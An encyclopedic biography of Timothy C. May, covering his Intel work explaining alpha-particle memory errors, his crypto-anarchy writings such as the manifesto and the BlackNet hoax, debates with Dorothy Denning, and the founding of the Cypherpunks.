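# Timothy C. May: Intel physicist, Cypherpunks co-founder and crypto anarchist

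## From physics student to Intel: the discovery of alpha-particle memory errors

Timothy Christopher May (December 21, 1951 – December 13, 2018) was an American physicist and political writer. At Intel, where he worked from 1974 to 1986, he discovered why memory chips were losing bits at random. He later became better known for arguing that encryption would let people deal with one another privately and untraceably, beyond the reach of governments. He called this crypto anarchy. His argument relied on public-key encryption, in which a published key locks messages and a secret key opens them. May wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in 1988. In 1992 he, Eric Hughes and John Gilmore founded the Cypherpunks, a group and mailing list for spreading strong encryption. He also wrote for the Extropians list, begun in 1991, whose members were mostly libertarian futurists interested in life extension,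 nanotechnology and AI.

Biographies differ on whether May was 34 or 35 when he left Intel. Popper's New York Times obituary, *Timothy C. May, Early Advocate of Internet Privacy, Dies at 66* (2018), gives his age as 34. May gave the year as 1986, and he didn't turn 35 until December 21 of that year, so 34 is almost certainly right. He died at his home in Corralitos, California, eight days before his 67th birthday.

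### A physicist without a doctorate

May's father was in the Navy, and the family moved between California, Virginia and France. In 1970 May turned down offers from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to attend the University of California, Santa Barbara, and took the Regents Scholarship that Berkeley had awarded him with him. He later conceded that Santa Barbara was the lesser school overall, but said its College of Creative Studies suited his interests better. May gave this account in a comment on the blog of the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, who reprinted it in *Tim May 1951-2018*.

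By about 1972, May recalled, the job market for physicists was shrinking. Funding for high-energy physics was falling, and universities had hired many professors in the boom after Sputnik who were still 30 years or more from retirement. There were stories of people with doctorates driving taxis, and faculty were warning students that few of them would get a real position. May calculated that a doctorate would take him until 1980 or 1982, followed by four to eight years or more of temporary research posts, and he did not apply to graduate school.

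He went instead to Intel, then six years old, which he called a small semiconductor company. Craig Barrett hired him in 1974, May (1995) told the Cypherpunks in *Corrections about Bob Noyce and Intel*. Barrett was a materials scientist who, two decades later, was in line to become the company's president. May had learned semiconductor physics from a 1967 textbook by Andrew Grove, who was by then one of the people running Intel.

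### The bits that flipped

Intel's main business at the time was dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Ziegler, in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, describes the original cell as one transistor next to a capacitor made of a metal and oxide layer over the silicon. To write a bit, the chip switches the transistor on and lets charge in or out. To read the bit, it switches the transistor on again and senses the charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting every cell, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". The stored bit can be pictured as a tiny well under the capacitor that is full of electrons for one value and empty for the other.

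In the mid-1970s some of these bits began to change on their own. Pete Thomas, who worked in Intel's memory systems division, described the problem in an interview that Jeff Katz wrote up for the Computer History Museum (*Notes from Interview with Pete Thomas*, 2006). The division had built a "solid-state disc" for General Electric out of more than 5,000 memory chips and left it running overnight for a last check. In the morning three chips had failed. The engineers replaced them and sent the bad ones back for analysis, where they passed every test. The next morning three different chips had failed, and the pattern continued for several nights. Someone joked about cosmic rays. According to the notes, it took three months to establish that the package around the chip was radioactive. Thomas was speaking some thirty years later and did not mention May, so his account is better evidence of the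 symptoms than of who solved the problem.

Engineers call such a flip a soft error because the chip is undamaged and the cell works normally once rewritten. These errors were puzzling because they almost never recurred in the same place, as errors from a manufacturing defect would.

May credited his success to an unusual mix of knowledge. Most of his colleagues were electrical engineers who thought in terms of circuits, while he thought about what was happening in the silicon and also knew some geology. Intel sealed its chips in ceramic and glass, which are made from minerals that contain traces of uranium and thorium. Both elements emit alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, as they decay. An alpha particle cannot get through a sheet of paper, so a source outside the package would be harmless. But the ceramic lid sat directly over the bare chip, with nothing solid in between.

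According to the *cosmic rays* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of hacker slang, Intel ruled out cosmic rays as the cause of the errors by building a 25-ton lead safe, the world's largest. The company put one memory board inside and an identical one outside, and found no difference in their error rates. This story is folklore, though it may be true. The test would have been weak, because the cosmic-ray particles that upset chips at ground level are mostly neutrons, which pass easily through heavy shielding.

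### How one particle flips one bit

The energies are what make the explanation work. Alpha particles from the uranium and thorium decay chains carry between about 4 and 9 million electronvolts (MeV). As one plows into silicon it knocks electrons loose, and each electron leaves behind a positively charged gap, a "hole". Making one such pair costs about 3.6 electronvolts, the figure given in *Soft Errors from Alpha Particles*. A particle of 5 MeV that stops in the silicon therefore makes

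5,000,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.4 million pairs.

One electron carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the freed electrons carry about 0.22 picocoulombs (trillionths of a coulomb) in total. By 1976 the difference between a 1 and a 0 in a dynamic memory cell had shrunk to less than half a million electrons, or 0.08 picocoulombs. A single particle could therefore release nearly three times the charge that separated the cell's two states.

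Some of the freed electrons fall back into holes, and others drift away into the bulk of the chip. The electric field of an empty well pulls in electrons that come near it, and if enough arrive, the chip reads the well as full. A full well has no room for more electrons and keeps its value, so the errors occur only in empty wells. The smallest stray charge that flips a cell is called its critical charge. If the critical charge is half a million electrons, the well has to collect a little over a third of the electrons a 5 MeV particle frees.

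Beta particles and gamma rays, the other common kinds of radioactivity, spread their charge too thinly to upset a memory cell. According to *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by the retired IBM engineer Rauch, beta particles travel several millimeters through silicon and gamma rays several centimeters. An alpha particle stops within 20 to 50 micrometers and leaves all its charge close to the working parts of the chip.

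### The papers of 1978 and 1979

May and his Intel colleague Murray H. Woods presented the finding in April 1978 at the International Reliability Physics Symposium as "A New Physical Mechanism for Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories". A journal version, "Alpha-Particle-Induced Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories", followed in January 1979. Decades later, Rauch called the work "amazingly complete". May and Woods traced the failures to uranium, thorium and their decay products in the ceramic lid, and they introduced the idea of critical charge. They also held polonium-210, a strong alpha emitter, over working chips to quickly produce errors that would otherwise have taken months to collect. Thorium sources also became common in such tests because their mix of energies is close to that of real package contamination. May and Woods went on to simulate error rates and measure how the effect changes as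 cells shrink.

By Rauch's figures, the lids gave off 200 to 700 alpha particles per square centimeter in 1,000 hours, or one every hour and a half to five hours. The resulting error rate was 1 to 3 percent per chip per 1,000 hours. An owner of a single chip would have waited four to eleven years, on average, for an error and would then have attributed it to something else. Thomas's machine had 5,000 chips, so at the same rate it would have had between 0.6 and 1.8 errors in a twelve-hour night. He remembered three, which is reasonably close given how rough both numbers are.

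It also follows that nearly all the particles caused no errors. A chip with a face of only a tenth of a square centimeter would have taken 20 to 70 hits in those 1,000 hours and averaged a few hundredths of an error. The chips of the mid-1970s were only just vulnerable, but denser chips were a worry because their smaller cells would hold less charge. In the same month as the Intel journal paper, Yaney, Nelson and Vanskike (1979) of Bell Laboratories, in *Alpha-particle tracks in silicon and their effect on dynamic MOS RAM reliability*, reported soft errors in denser, 16-kilobit chips at fewer than 100 alpha particles per square centimeter per 1,000 hours, less than half of what the cleanest of Intel's lids emitted.

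The Intel chip was the 2107, which held 4 kilobits, though later writers have often got this wrong. Peterson, in *Radiation-induced errors in memory chips*, calls it a 16-kilobit part, and Stefanovici, Hwang and Schroeder (2015) likewise blame Intel's 16-kilobit generation. Joel Karp, who designed the chip, told Katz (2007), in *Notes from Interview with Joel Karp*, that it was a 4-kilobit device with 12 address lines, which can select exactly 2¹², or 4,096, cells. Karp presented the design in February 1972, and Rauch dates the chip's introduction to 1974. The confusion may have begun with the Bell Laboratories result, since 16-kilobit chips did suffer from the same problem.

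May and Woods were the first to explain radiation-induced memory errors at ground level, but others had encountered such errors before them. In 1975, engineers at Hughes Aircraft blamed cosmic rays for upsets in satellites. In 1976, staff at Los Alamos logged 152 memory errors in six months of running a Cray-1 supercomputer. *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* attributes those errors to neutrons from cosmic rays, but nobody at Los Alamos knew that at the time. Intel let May and Woods publish their explanation. Jeff Berkowitz, a reader of Woit's blog, recalled that the company could have kept the knowledge as a commercial advantage.

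### What the industry changed

Thomas's division fixed its machine with error-correcting codes, which makers of magnetic discs already used to get around bad spots on the disc surface. The memory stores extra check bits beside the data, which the system uses to find and correct a wrong bit. A common arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single-bit error and detect any double-bit error. This suits soft errors well, because they are rare and usually affect one bit at a time. The codes require extra memory and add a small delay to each read and write.

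Chipmakers also tried to reduce the radiation reaching the chip. They bought purer ceramics and metals, measured the alpha particles emitted by incoming materials, and put polymer layers between the chip and its package. Intel's supply seems to have been unusually contaminated. Rauch reports that its ceramic vendor had a plant in Colorado that used water contaminated by uranium mine tailings upstream. He gives 20 to 50 alpha particles per square centimeter per 1,000 hours as a typical specification for ceramic, roughly a tenth of what Intel's lids emitted, though that specification probably reflects the clean-up that followed the discovery. IBM once traced a burst of errors to contaminated nitric acid, whose supplier had used a faulty ionizer containing polonium to blow dust out of the bottles.

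Intel also raised the charge stored in each cell. Popular biographies claim, without a source, that it escaped the problem by moving to plastic packages, but neither Thomas nor Rauch mentions this. Plastic would have helped only in part. In *About Alpha radiation*, a message sent to the Cypherpunks list from a Motorola address, Levy (1999) explained that low-alpha molding compounds reduce the errors in plastic packages but don't eliminate them, and that ceramic is even harder to control.

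### Why cosmic rays took over

May said later that the cosmic-ray corollary had been obvious to him, but that in 1978 cosmic rays were insignificant next to alpha particles. He was probably right that alpha particles caused more errors in the chips of the day, though "insignificant" was perhaps a little strong. In 1979 Ziegler, then at IBM, and William Lanford of Yale predicted that cosmic rays would cause errors in computer memories on the ground, but engineers still expected the effect to be small in the new 64-kilobit chips. Ziegler's later figures for 256-kilobit chips of about 1985 imply half a million cosmic-ray errors per megabit in a billion hours. The alpha-particle rate for Intel's 4-kilobit chips, in the same units, was 2.5 to 7.5 million, or five to fifteen times higher, though the comparison is loose because the chips are from different generations.

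Cosmic rays then became a more important source of errors relative to the alpha particles May had studied. The cosmic rays that matter at ground level arrive as neutrons, left over from particle showers high in the atmosphere. A neutron has no charge and frees no electrons directly, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the fragments free electrons in the chip much as an alpha particle does. Packaging cannot keep neutrons out. In *Soft Error Rate and Stored Charge Requirements in Advanced High-Density SRAMs* (1993), Lage, Burnett and colleagues at Motorola gave two reasons why these events had become the main cause of errors in static memory, which needs no refreshing. Purer materials had reduced the number of alpha particles, and each alpha particle delivered less charge to the cell in smaller, more heavily doped devices.

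*Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, a 1996 review by O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, describes how IBM tested whether cosmic rays caused memory errors. Engineers ran 864 commercial 4-megabit DRAM modules near sea level for 4,671 hours and recorded 24 errors. They then ran the same modules for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 meters of rock and recorded none. The rock blocks neutrons produced by cosmic rays but not alpha particles from inside the package, so virtually all the errors had come from cosmic rays. An older IBM chip, tested at several altitudes, had a cosmic-ray error rate more than ten times higher in Leadville, Colorado, at 3.1 kilometers, than at sea level. Intel eventually tested 45-nanometer static memory at the bottom of a deep salt mine for a year. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Intel Is Investigating Server Errors Caused By Background Radiation*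 reported that more than 90 percent of the particles behind the errors came from outside the chip and its packaging.

DRAM remained usable as it grew denser, despite earlier fears. Ziegler found that its errors per bit from cosmic rays had fallen about a million-fold in 15 years, largely because designers moved the stored charge out of the open silicon and into insulated trenches or stacks, where stray electrons could not reach it. In static memory, errors per bit fell only about tenfold while the number of bits per chip rose a thousandfold, so the typical chip failed about a hundred times more often. For later generations, Rauch worries about single particles that upset several neighboring cells at once, because the usual error-correcting code cannot fix two wrong bits in the same word.

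### Leaving at 34

The discovery made May well known inside Intel, and he got his own laboratory. In what is evidently his own comment under *What Graduate School in Theoretical Physics is Really Like*, another post on Woit's blog, May remembers daily results going up through Barrett and Grove to Gordon Moore, "like working on the Manhattan Project". Only three years earlier he had been sitting on cushions in his apartment with Richard Feynman. In 1981 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him and Woods its W.R.G. Baker Award for the January 1979 paper.

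He also had stock options in Intel, which was growing fast. By the timetable he had worked out as a student, he could easily still have been a postdoc in 1986. That year he calculated that the options would support him for the rest of his life, and he resigned.

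## The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto and the argument over it

After leaving Intel, May spent his days reading science fiction on the beach and began a novel about a society transformed by encryption and anonymity. The novel came to nothing. Heather Brooke, reviewing Andy Greenberg's book on the people behind WikiLeaks, quotes May's explanation: "I wanted to actually build this elaborate world I was imagining."

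Two works of fiction supplied much of that world. May read Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in 1967, for three days without stopping, according to *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66* (Epstein, 2018). Rand's heroes withdraw to Galt's Gulch, a Colorado valley that an invisible shield protects from the government. In 1986 a friend gave May a photocopy of Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella "True Names", in which hackers meet in a virtual world where the government cannot identify them. May combined the two by imagining a Galt's Gulch on a computer network, with cryptography as its shield, according to Reason's *How Will Bitcoin Lead to More Freedom?*

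The politics of crypto anarchy came from anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets and voluntary contracts should replace the state. The economist Murray Rothbard had developed it decades earlier, proposing that private firms supply even the police and the courts. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, a paper from the mid-1990s, May defined crypto anarchy as the "cyberspatial realization" of this doctrine. Rothbard's program required people to abolish the state. May's contribution was the idea that they could make their dealings invisible to it instead.

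### Salin's objection and Chaum's answer

In December 1987 a friend introduced May to Phil Salin, an economist who was building an online market for advice, the American Information Exchange. The idea bored May. He remembered telling Salin that people weren't going to sell "surfboard recommendations", and that the market should deal anonymously in secrets, such as the plans for the B-1 bomber. According to Reason's *Before the Web*, Salin objected that there was no way to pay the sellers. Cash was anonymous but could not be sent over a phone line, and a credit card payment would identify the buyer.

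A couple of days later May dug out the October 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. The cover story, by the cryptographer David Chaum, was "Security Without Identification: Transaction Systems to Make Big Brother Obsolete". Chaum described a way for a bank to issue digital coins without being able to tell later who had spent them. The method is called blinding, and small numbers are enough to illustrate it.

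The bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and again taking the remainder, which gives back the original number. Suppose Alice wants a signature on a coin with serial number 5, but doesn't want the bank to see the 5. She picks a secret random number, 2, and multiplies:

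5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.

The bank signs the 7, takes a dollar from Alice's account and sends back 28. Alice divides by her secret 2 and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank recognizes its signature but has never seen the number 5 and cannot connect it to Alice. It keeps a list of spent serial numbers so that nobody can use a coin twice. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

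May called the paper "an epiphany" but thought its scheme deeply flawed. The scheme hid the buyer but not the seller, who had to take the coin to the bank, and a seller of bomber plans needs anonymity at least as much as the buyer. Ten years later, in *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (1997), May was still looking for a fix, and favored newer proposals that would let anyone act as a mint. He also took the idea of untraceable email from Chaum, but added that he did not claim Chaum agreed with his politics.

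### The manifesto

May wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in an hour or an hour and a half. Epstein counts 497 words and dates it to September 1988, but May's own date of mid-1988 is better. He gave that date when he posted the text to the Cypherpunks list as *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1992), and recalled handing it out at the Crypto '88 conference in August 1988 and then at the Hackers Conference. He read it aloud at the first Cypherpunks meeting in September 1992. The posting dates from November 22, 1992, since he made it the day after another meeting, which he had announced for Saturday, November 21.

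The manifesto's opening line parodies Marx and Engels: "A specter is haunting the modern world, the specter of crypto anarchy." The name was also a joke. "Crypto" means hidden, and May had in mind Gore Vidal calling William F. Buckley a "crypto fascist" (Vidal's actual word was "crypto-Nazi"). May used "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler, which he said need not mean disorder.

Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

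1. People can encrypt their messages and route them so that outsiders can neither read them nor tell who is writing to whom.
2. People can deal with one another under digital pseudonyms, which are lasting identities that a secret key proves and that have no link to a legal name.
3. A lasting pseudonym can earn a reputation, and the fear of losing it will make people keep their agreements without a court to enforce them.
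4. A government can tax or regulate a deal only if it can see the deal or find the people who made it.

Governments will therefore be unable to tax or regulate such deals. May left the fourth step unstated, which turned out to matter most. He also left out digital money, despite Salin's objection.

Digital pseudonyms work through signatures like the bank's. The owner signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so readers can tell that two messages came from the same person without knowing who that person is.

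Reputation is a weaker safeguard than May suggested. A pseudonym is worth only the future business it will bring its owner, so a rational cheat will abandon it as soon as there is more than that to steal. Ou points out in *A Hundred Years of Crypto Anarchy* that Evolution, once the highest-rated online black market, disappeared with $12 million of its customers' money. To deal with dishonest mints, May proposed that testers buy coins anonymously and report any mint that failed to redeem them, and that users spread their money among many mints. This would limit the damage from any one theft, but it would not help victims get their money back.

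May had a better argument for why governments could not ban the technology piecemeal. If a government banned encryption on phone lines but let people own computers, people could encrypt messages at home and disguise them as something innocent. In one of May's examples, a two-hour digital audio tape could hide 160 megabytes in the least significant bits of the sound. An effective ban would therefore have to cover computers as well as phone lines, including those abroad, and would need inspections and harsh penalties. May concluded that there was "no middle ground" between crypto anarchy and a police state.

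In the manifesto, May predicted that governments would warn of drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security, and he conceded that "many of these concerns will be valid". He foresaw trade in stolen material and national secrets, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In 1997 he explained that extortionists usually get caught when they collect or spend the money, and people who want someone killed get caught when they ask around for a killer. Untraceable messages and payments, he argued, remove most of both risks. He also gave the example of a woman in an Islamic country who could use the same tools to find banned information about birth control. He thought nobody could build a system that would serve her and exclude the extortionist.

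May's forecasts about taxes were more modest than his slogans. When he reposted *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1993) for the Extropians on November 16, 1993, he said governments would "have a hard time collecting taxes". In an essay thirteen days later, he conceded that someone working for Lockheed or at a Safeway counter would keep paying them. He expected consultants, writers and sellers of information to hide their income, and everyone else to stop supporting the tax system once they heard about this. In 1997 he thought any major effect on taxation would take decades.

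### Ten remailers

Untraceable messages depended on remailers, servers that strip the sender's identity from a message and pass it on. In *The Crypto Singularity*, a November 1992 mailing list post whose title borrows Vinge's term, May calculated how much protection a chain of ten remailers would give. The sender wraps the message in ten layers of encryption, and each remailer removes one, revealing only the next address. Each remailer also waits for ten messages before sending them on, so that an observer cannot match incoming and outgoing messages.

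The watcher has ten messages to follow after the first remailer, ten more for each of those after the second, and so on. After ten remailers there are

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion, possible paths. May added at once that there would be far fewer than ten billion messages, and this matters more than he allowed. The sender can hide only among the people who are actually sending messages. In the same post he put the membership of the Cypherpunks at 150 to 200. If 200 people had each sent one message, all ten billion paths would have led back to those 200, and a random guess would have been right one time in 200. Three remailers, with a thousand paths, could already have covered everyone.

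The other seven help because some operators may keep records or cooperate with the police, and a longer chain is more likely to include one who does neither. But if only one of the ten is honest, the sender is hidden only among the ten messages that passed through that machine together. May called the origin of such a message "effectively untraceable", which was too strong for a network of that size, since a police force can investigate 200 people.

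### BlackNet

In 1993 May combined these ideas in a hoax. He wrote an anonymous advertisement for BlackNet, a purported organization that bought and sold secrets and regarded nation-states, export laws and patents as "relics of the pre-cyberspace era". The advertisement included a public key and instructions for making contact.

Someone with a secret to sell would encrypt an offer with BlackNet's key, include their own key for the reply, and send the message through a chain of remailers to a public newsgroup. BlackNet would be one of thousands of readers, so nobody could tell which of them the message was for. It would reply in the same way, and the two sides could negotiate for as long as they liked without either learning who the other was. May acknowledged that the system still lacked an untraceable way to pay.

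May owned up to BlackNet on the Extropians list on October 1, 1993, and forwarded the message to the Cypherpunks as *BlackNet Investigations* (1993). It began with another spoof, an offer of secret-police files from East Germany and the Soviet Union. May reported that some Extropians had asked BlackNet for their own dossiers and others had sent threats. A few had played along, saying they were "shocked, simply shocked" at what it had on them. He told the Cypherpunks to delete the message if they weren't interested, because his posts on crypto anarchy often drew complaints that not everyone on the list was an anarchist. In *Crypto Anarchy*, a chapter of his FAQ for the group, he wrote that some members who had thought crypto anarchy through were disturbed by where it led. E. Dean Tribble, a computer scientist who had worked for Salin, later called May the "shock jock" of the movement and said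 that BlackNet was a negative consequence of the technology and should never have been a goal.

May meant to show that such a market was feasible and that private dossiers were coming whether people liked it or not. He already kept years of posts from both lists in a searchable database at home, and he predicted that within ten years any employer would be able to search a decade of newsgroup posts for embarrassing material. This became possible about two years later, when Deja News opened a searchable archive of newsgroups in 1995.

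The advertisement also spread further than he had planned. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned its employees to report any contact with BlackNet, and someone offered May information about CIA operations against African diplomats in Washington. He maintained that nobody ever used BlackNet for espionage, so it tested how strangers could make contact but not the market itself. He returned to it in "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy", an essay he wrote for a new edition of Vinge's novella and excerpted on the list as *BlackNet* (1998). His main example there was ordinary credit data. US law limits how long credit agencies may report an old bankruptcy, but a lender could buy the full record from a database in a country without such a law, or from one with no traceable location.

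### Denning's reply

May's most serious critic was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions includes her 1993 warning that communications beyond the reach of court-ordered wiretaps would become "sanctuaries for criminality". She answered May directly in *The future of cryptography* (1996). She argued that crypto anarchy was undesirable because a society without government would be neither free nor civil, and that May's own list of likely crimes supported her view. She compared unrestricted encryption to a car with no brakes, no license plate and no way in for an owner who has locked the keys inside.

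Denning also denied that crypto anarchy was inevitable. Her alternative was key escrow, in which a trusted party holds a spare key and releases it under a court order. The US government had proposed a version in 1993, the Clipper chip, which split each chip's key between two federal agencies. Denning thought that most people would accept escrow voluntarily. It would help companies that lost their keys, and one data-recovery firm told her that it got about 18 calls a day from businesses locked out of their own files. It would also help software makers export strong encryption, which the US allowed only with escrow. If voluntary adoption failed, she argued, governments could license encryption products. Criminals would still find unlicensed products, but these would be harder to get and would not work with everyone else's.

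This last point is Denning's best, because it doesn't require a perfect ban. May had argued that governments could not stop determined users. Denning answered that they didn't need to, as long as strong encryption stayed inconvenient enough for ordinary people to ignore. May never really engaged with this argument. In *Re: Doctor Denning* (1996), he told the list that there were essentially no points to rebut, though he conceded that better criticisms existed and that the anarcho-capitalist David Friedman had made some over dinner.

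Denning then looked for evidence with William Baugh, a former FBI official. They collected more than 20 cases in which police had encountered encryption, and found that investigators had usually got the key from the suspect, broken the code or used other evidence. In her *Declaration on Encryption Policy* (1997), Denning insisted that her view had not changed, but recommended no restrictions on the use of encryption within the United States. Some weeks later, she told the reporter in Garfinkel (1997), *Encryption expert revises views*, that she no longer had a position on what to do. In an afterword for Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001), she called her 1996 article "overly alarmist".

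May complained that Denning had changed her mind about controls only because the numbers were low, and not on principle. Another subscriber replied in *Re: Denning backs away from GAK* (1997) that this was fine, since her case had never rested on principle. ("GAK" was the list's abbreviation for government access to keys.) But her findings were also awkward for May, because she had found that encryption was doing little to stop the police.

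In one of her cases, for example, Carlos Salgado stole about 100,000 credit card numbers, negotiated their sale in encrypted email and took the first payments by anonymous wire transfer. The buyer was the FBI, which arrested him when he brought the disc to San Francisco airport. However, she interviewed investigators about cases they knew of, so her evidence would not include crimes that encryption had hidden completely.

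### What governments can do without reading the traffic

Pluralistic's *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* (2022) gives the strongest form of the cypherpunk claim, that communities behind unbreakable ciphers would be immune from state spying, "and thus state control". The central dispute is whether immunity from spying would bring immunity from control. Salin had doubted it from the start. Morningstar remembered him as believing that government had a long history of meeting new challenges and "somehow having its way". A government that cannot read a message may still be able to arrest the sender, order a company to cut off service, or demand a passport from anyone exchanging digital money for dollars.

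Johan Helsingius's Finnish remailer, an early case, used no encryption and required users to trust him. May thought its location put it out of reach of most countries' courts. In February 1995 Finnish police, acting on a complaint from the Church of Scientology, made Helsingius reveal a user's address, and he closed the service the following year. The chains of encrypted remailers that May preferred would have protected the user better, because no single operator knows both the sender and the recipient.

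WikiLeaks came closer to BlackNet, although its founder, Julian Assange, was publicly known. He had posted to the Cypherpunks list from 1995 as "Proff". WikiLeaks' best-known source, Chelsea Manning, went to prison because someone she confided in during an online chat reported her, and no one had to break any encryption. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which began taking bitcoin six months later. Assange spent seven years in Ecuador's London embassy and five in a British prison before pleading guilty in 2024 to a charge under the US Espionage Act. The leaked files are still online, so May was right that governments could not take the information back, but they could punish the people they were able to identify.

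Bitcoin fills the gap that Salin found in 1987, since it needs no bank that a government could close. But it is far less private than Chaum's coins. A public ledger records every payment under pseudonymous addresses. When one payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls them all, so an analyst can group them. If any address in the group has dealt with an exchange that checks identity documents, a subpoena to the exchange can identify the owner of the whole group. Katie Haun, who set up the US government's first cryptocurrency task force, prosecuted two corrupt federal agents who had worked on the case against Silk Road, an online drug market that took bitcoin.

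The sums have since become very large. In October 2025 US prosecutors moved to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, from Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom they accused of running forced-labor scam compounds. The coins were already in US custody. In February of that year, hackers had stolen about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, another cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. Within a week the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said about 69 percent of the money was still traceable but less than 4 percent had been frozen. Tracing can show a government where the money is, but the government still needs someone within its reach to act on, which it lacks in this case because North Korea does not hand over its hackers.

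Tornado Cash is a program that mixes cryptocurrency payments much as remailers mix messages. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on the program's self-running code, because nobody owned it or could switch it off, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the more serious charges. May's argument holds fairly well for the code, but he also needed it to hold for people, and Storm's conviction counts against that.

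### May's verdict in 2018

In October 2018, ten years after the Bitcoin white paper, CoinDesk asked May for his thoughts, and he sent 30 pages. CoinDesk published them as *Enough with the ICO-Me-So-Horny-Get-Rich-Quick-Lambo Crypto* (2018). May complained about greed, hype, and losses of hundreds of millions of dollars through fraud and programming errors. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Legendary cypherpunk declares cryptocurrency is failing its creators* (2018), he said that people had been excited about using Bitcoin to get around controls, for "exotic new uses like Silk Road".

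He mainly criticized the exchanges for their passport checks, frozen accounts and reports of suspicious activity to what he called the local secret police. He feared that regulated cryptocurrency would help to build a "dossier society", the phrase Chaum had used in 1985 for the danger his coins were meant to prevent. He said of Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, "I think Satoshi would barf." May, who died two months later, still saw a choice between freedom and centralized systems that require permission, but Popper quotes him as saying he could not "give a ringing endorsement to where we are".

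## Co-founding the Cypherpunks and writing the Cyphernomicon

May had written a manifesto by 1988 but had no group behind it until 1992, when his conversations with the programmer Eric Hughes led Hughes to host a gathering that September. May (1994) recalled the meeting in *The Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the group. People sat on the floor and spent the morning on the basics of cryptography. In the afternoon they played the "Crypto Game", an exercise with remailers, digital money and information for sale. According to the guide's chapter *Goals and Ideology* (May, 1994), the group's purpose was to turn academic cryptography into programs that people could run.

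One such program, Phil Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), had come out in June 1991 as free software that brought public-key encryption to personal computers. Version 2.0 appeared, by May's account, in the week of the meeting, and everyone there got a copy. Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*, told the group they were "just a bunch of cypherpunks", and they kept the name.

The mailing list came out of a walk to a bagel shop in Oakland the next day, which May described in a message that appears in LinuxSecurity's *Tim May's Insights on The Future of The Cypherpunks Mailing List* (2001). He, Hughes and Hugh Daniel were discussing how to keep the spirit of the meeting going when Hughes or Daniel suggested a list. Daniel offered to set it up on a machine belonging to John Gilmore, who had been the fifth employee of Sun Microsystems and had retired with millions. Gilmore agreed,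 and also let the group meet monthly at the offices of Cygnus Support, a software company he had co-founded.

Accounts therefore differ on who founded the Cypherpunks. They usually name May, Hughes and Gilmore, but some writers add Daniel. May was annoyed with Gilmore when he wrote the 2001 message, which gave him a motive to play down Gilmore's part. But he had already named Daniel in the 1994 guide as one of the three who planned the list, so the story is probably accurate.

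By April 1993 the list had more than 400 members, and in 1994 it had between 500 and 700. May told newcomers to expect 30 to 60 messages a day. He put the total at 24,000 posts, which is 40 a day for 600 days. The list's first 600 days ended in the late spring of 1994, so he probably worked out the figure while drafting the guide, and the total was higher by the time he released it in September.

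Nobody was formally in charge. Hughes administered the list and Daniel looked after the machine. May supposed they could remove someone from the list, but he knew of no case where they had done so. They had not even expelled a subscriber named Detweiler, who posted under various false names and often attached May's signature block and phone number.

### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, its version of the key escrow that Denning favored. The chip would scramble phone calls but let police with a court order listen in. May had warned of such plans the previous October.

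Eight days after the announcement, 25 to 30 people came to an emergency meeting at Cygnus, and others joined from Boston and northern Virginia by internet conference call. They encrypted the call until one site complained about the sound. In *MEETING SUMMARY*, May (1993) reported the group's best guess at the government's strategy. Government offices would buy Clipper phones and probably require the firms they dealt with to use them, until the chip became the standard in practice. The law could then make it compulsory.

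The group discussed boycotts and a list of embarrassing questions for the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Another plan was to work out the Clipper chip's secret algorithm and publish it, so that someone with an ordinary computer could talk to a Clipper phone without handing over any keys. The Boston members took on public education, and the Washington members took on lobbying. Whitfield Diffie, the co-inventor of public-key encryption, thought that Clipper's failure might either embarrass the government so badly that it would never try again or provoke a ban on all unapproved encryption. May devised the slogan "Big Brother Inside", a play on the advertising of Intel, his former employer.

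The Cypherpunks happened to be on the cover of a national magazine that same month. In *A few notes on the WIRED article (kudos)*, Ferguson (1993) described May, Hughes and Gilmore in white plastic carnival masks, holding an American flag. The story inside, Steven Levy's *Crypto Rebels* (1993), called May the group's "in-house theoretician" and Hughes the moderator of its meetings. Levy wrote it before the Clipper announcement, but he already described the idea of escrowed keys and presented its supporters' views. Donn Parker, a computer security specialist, told Levy he did not think society could survive if people used the complete privacy then available to them. May admitted that his side would lose if Americans voted on cryptography, but he expected to win through technology.

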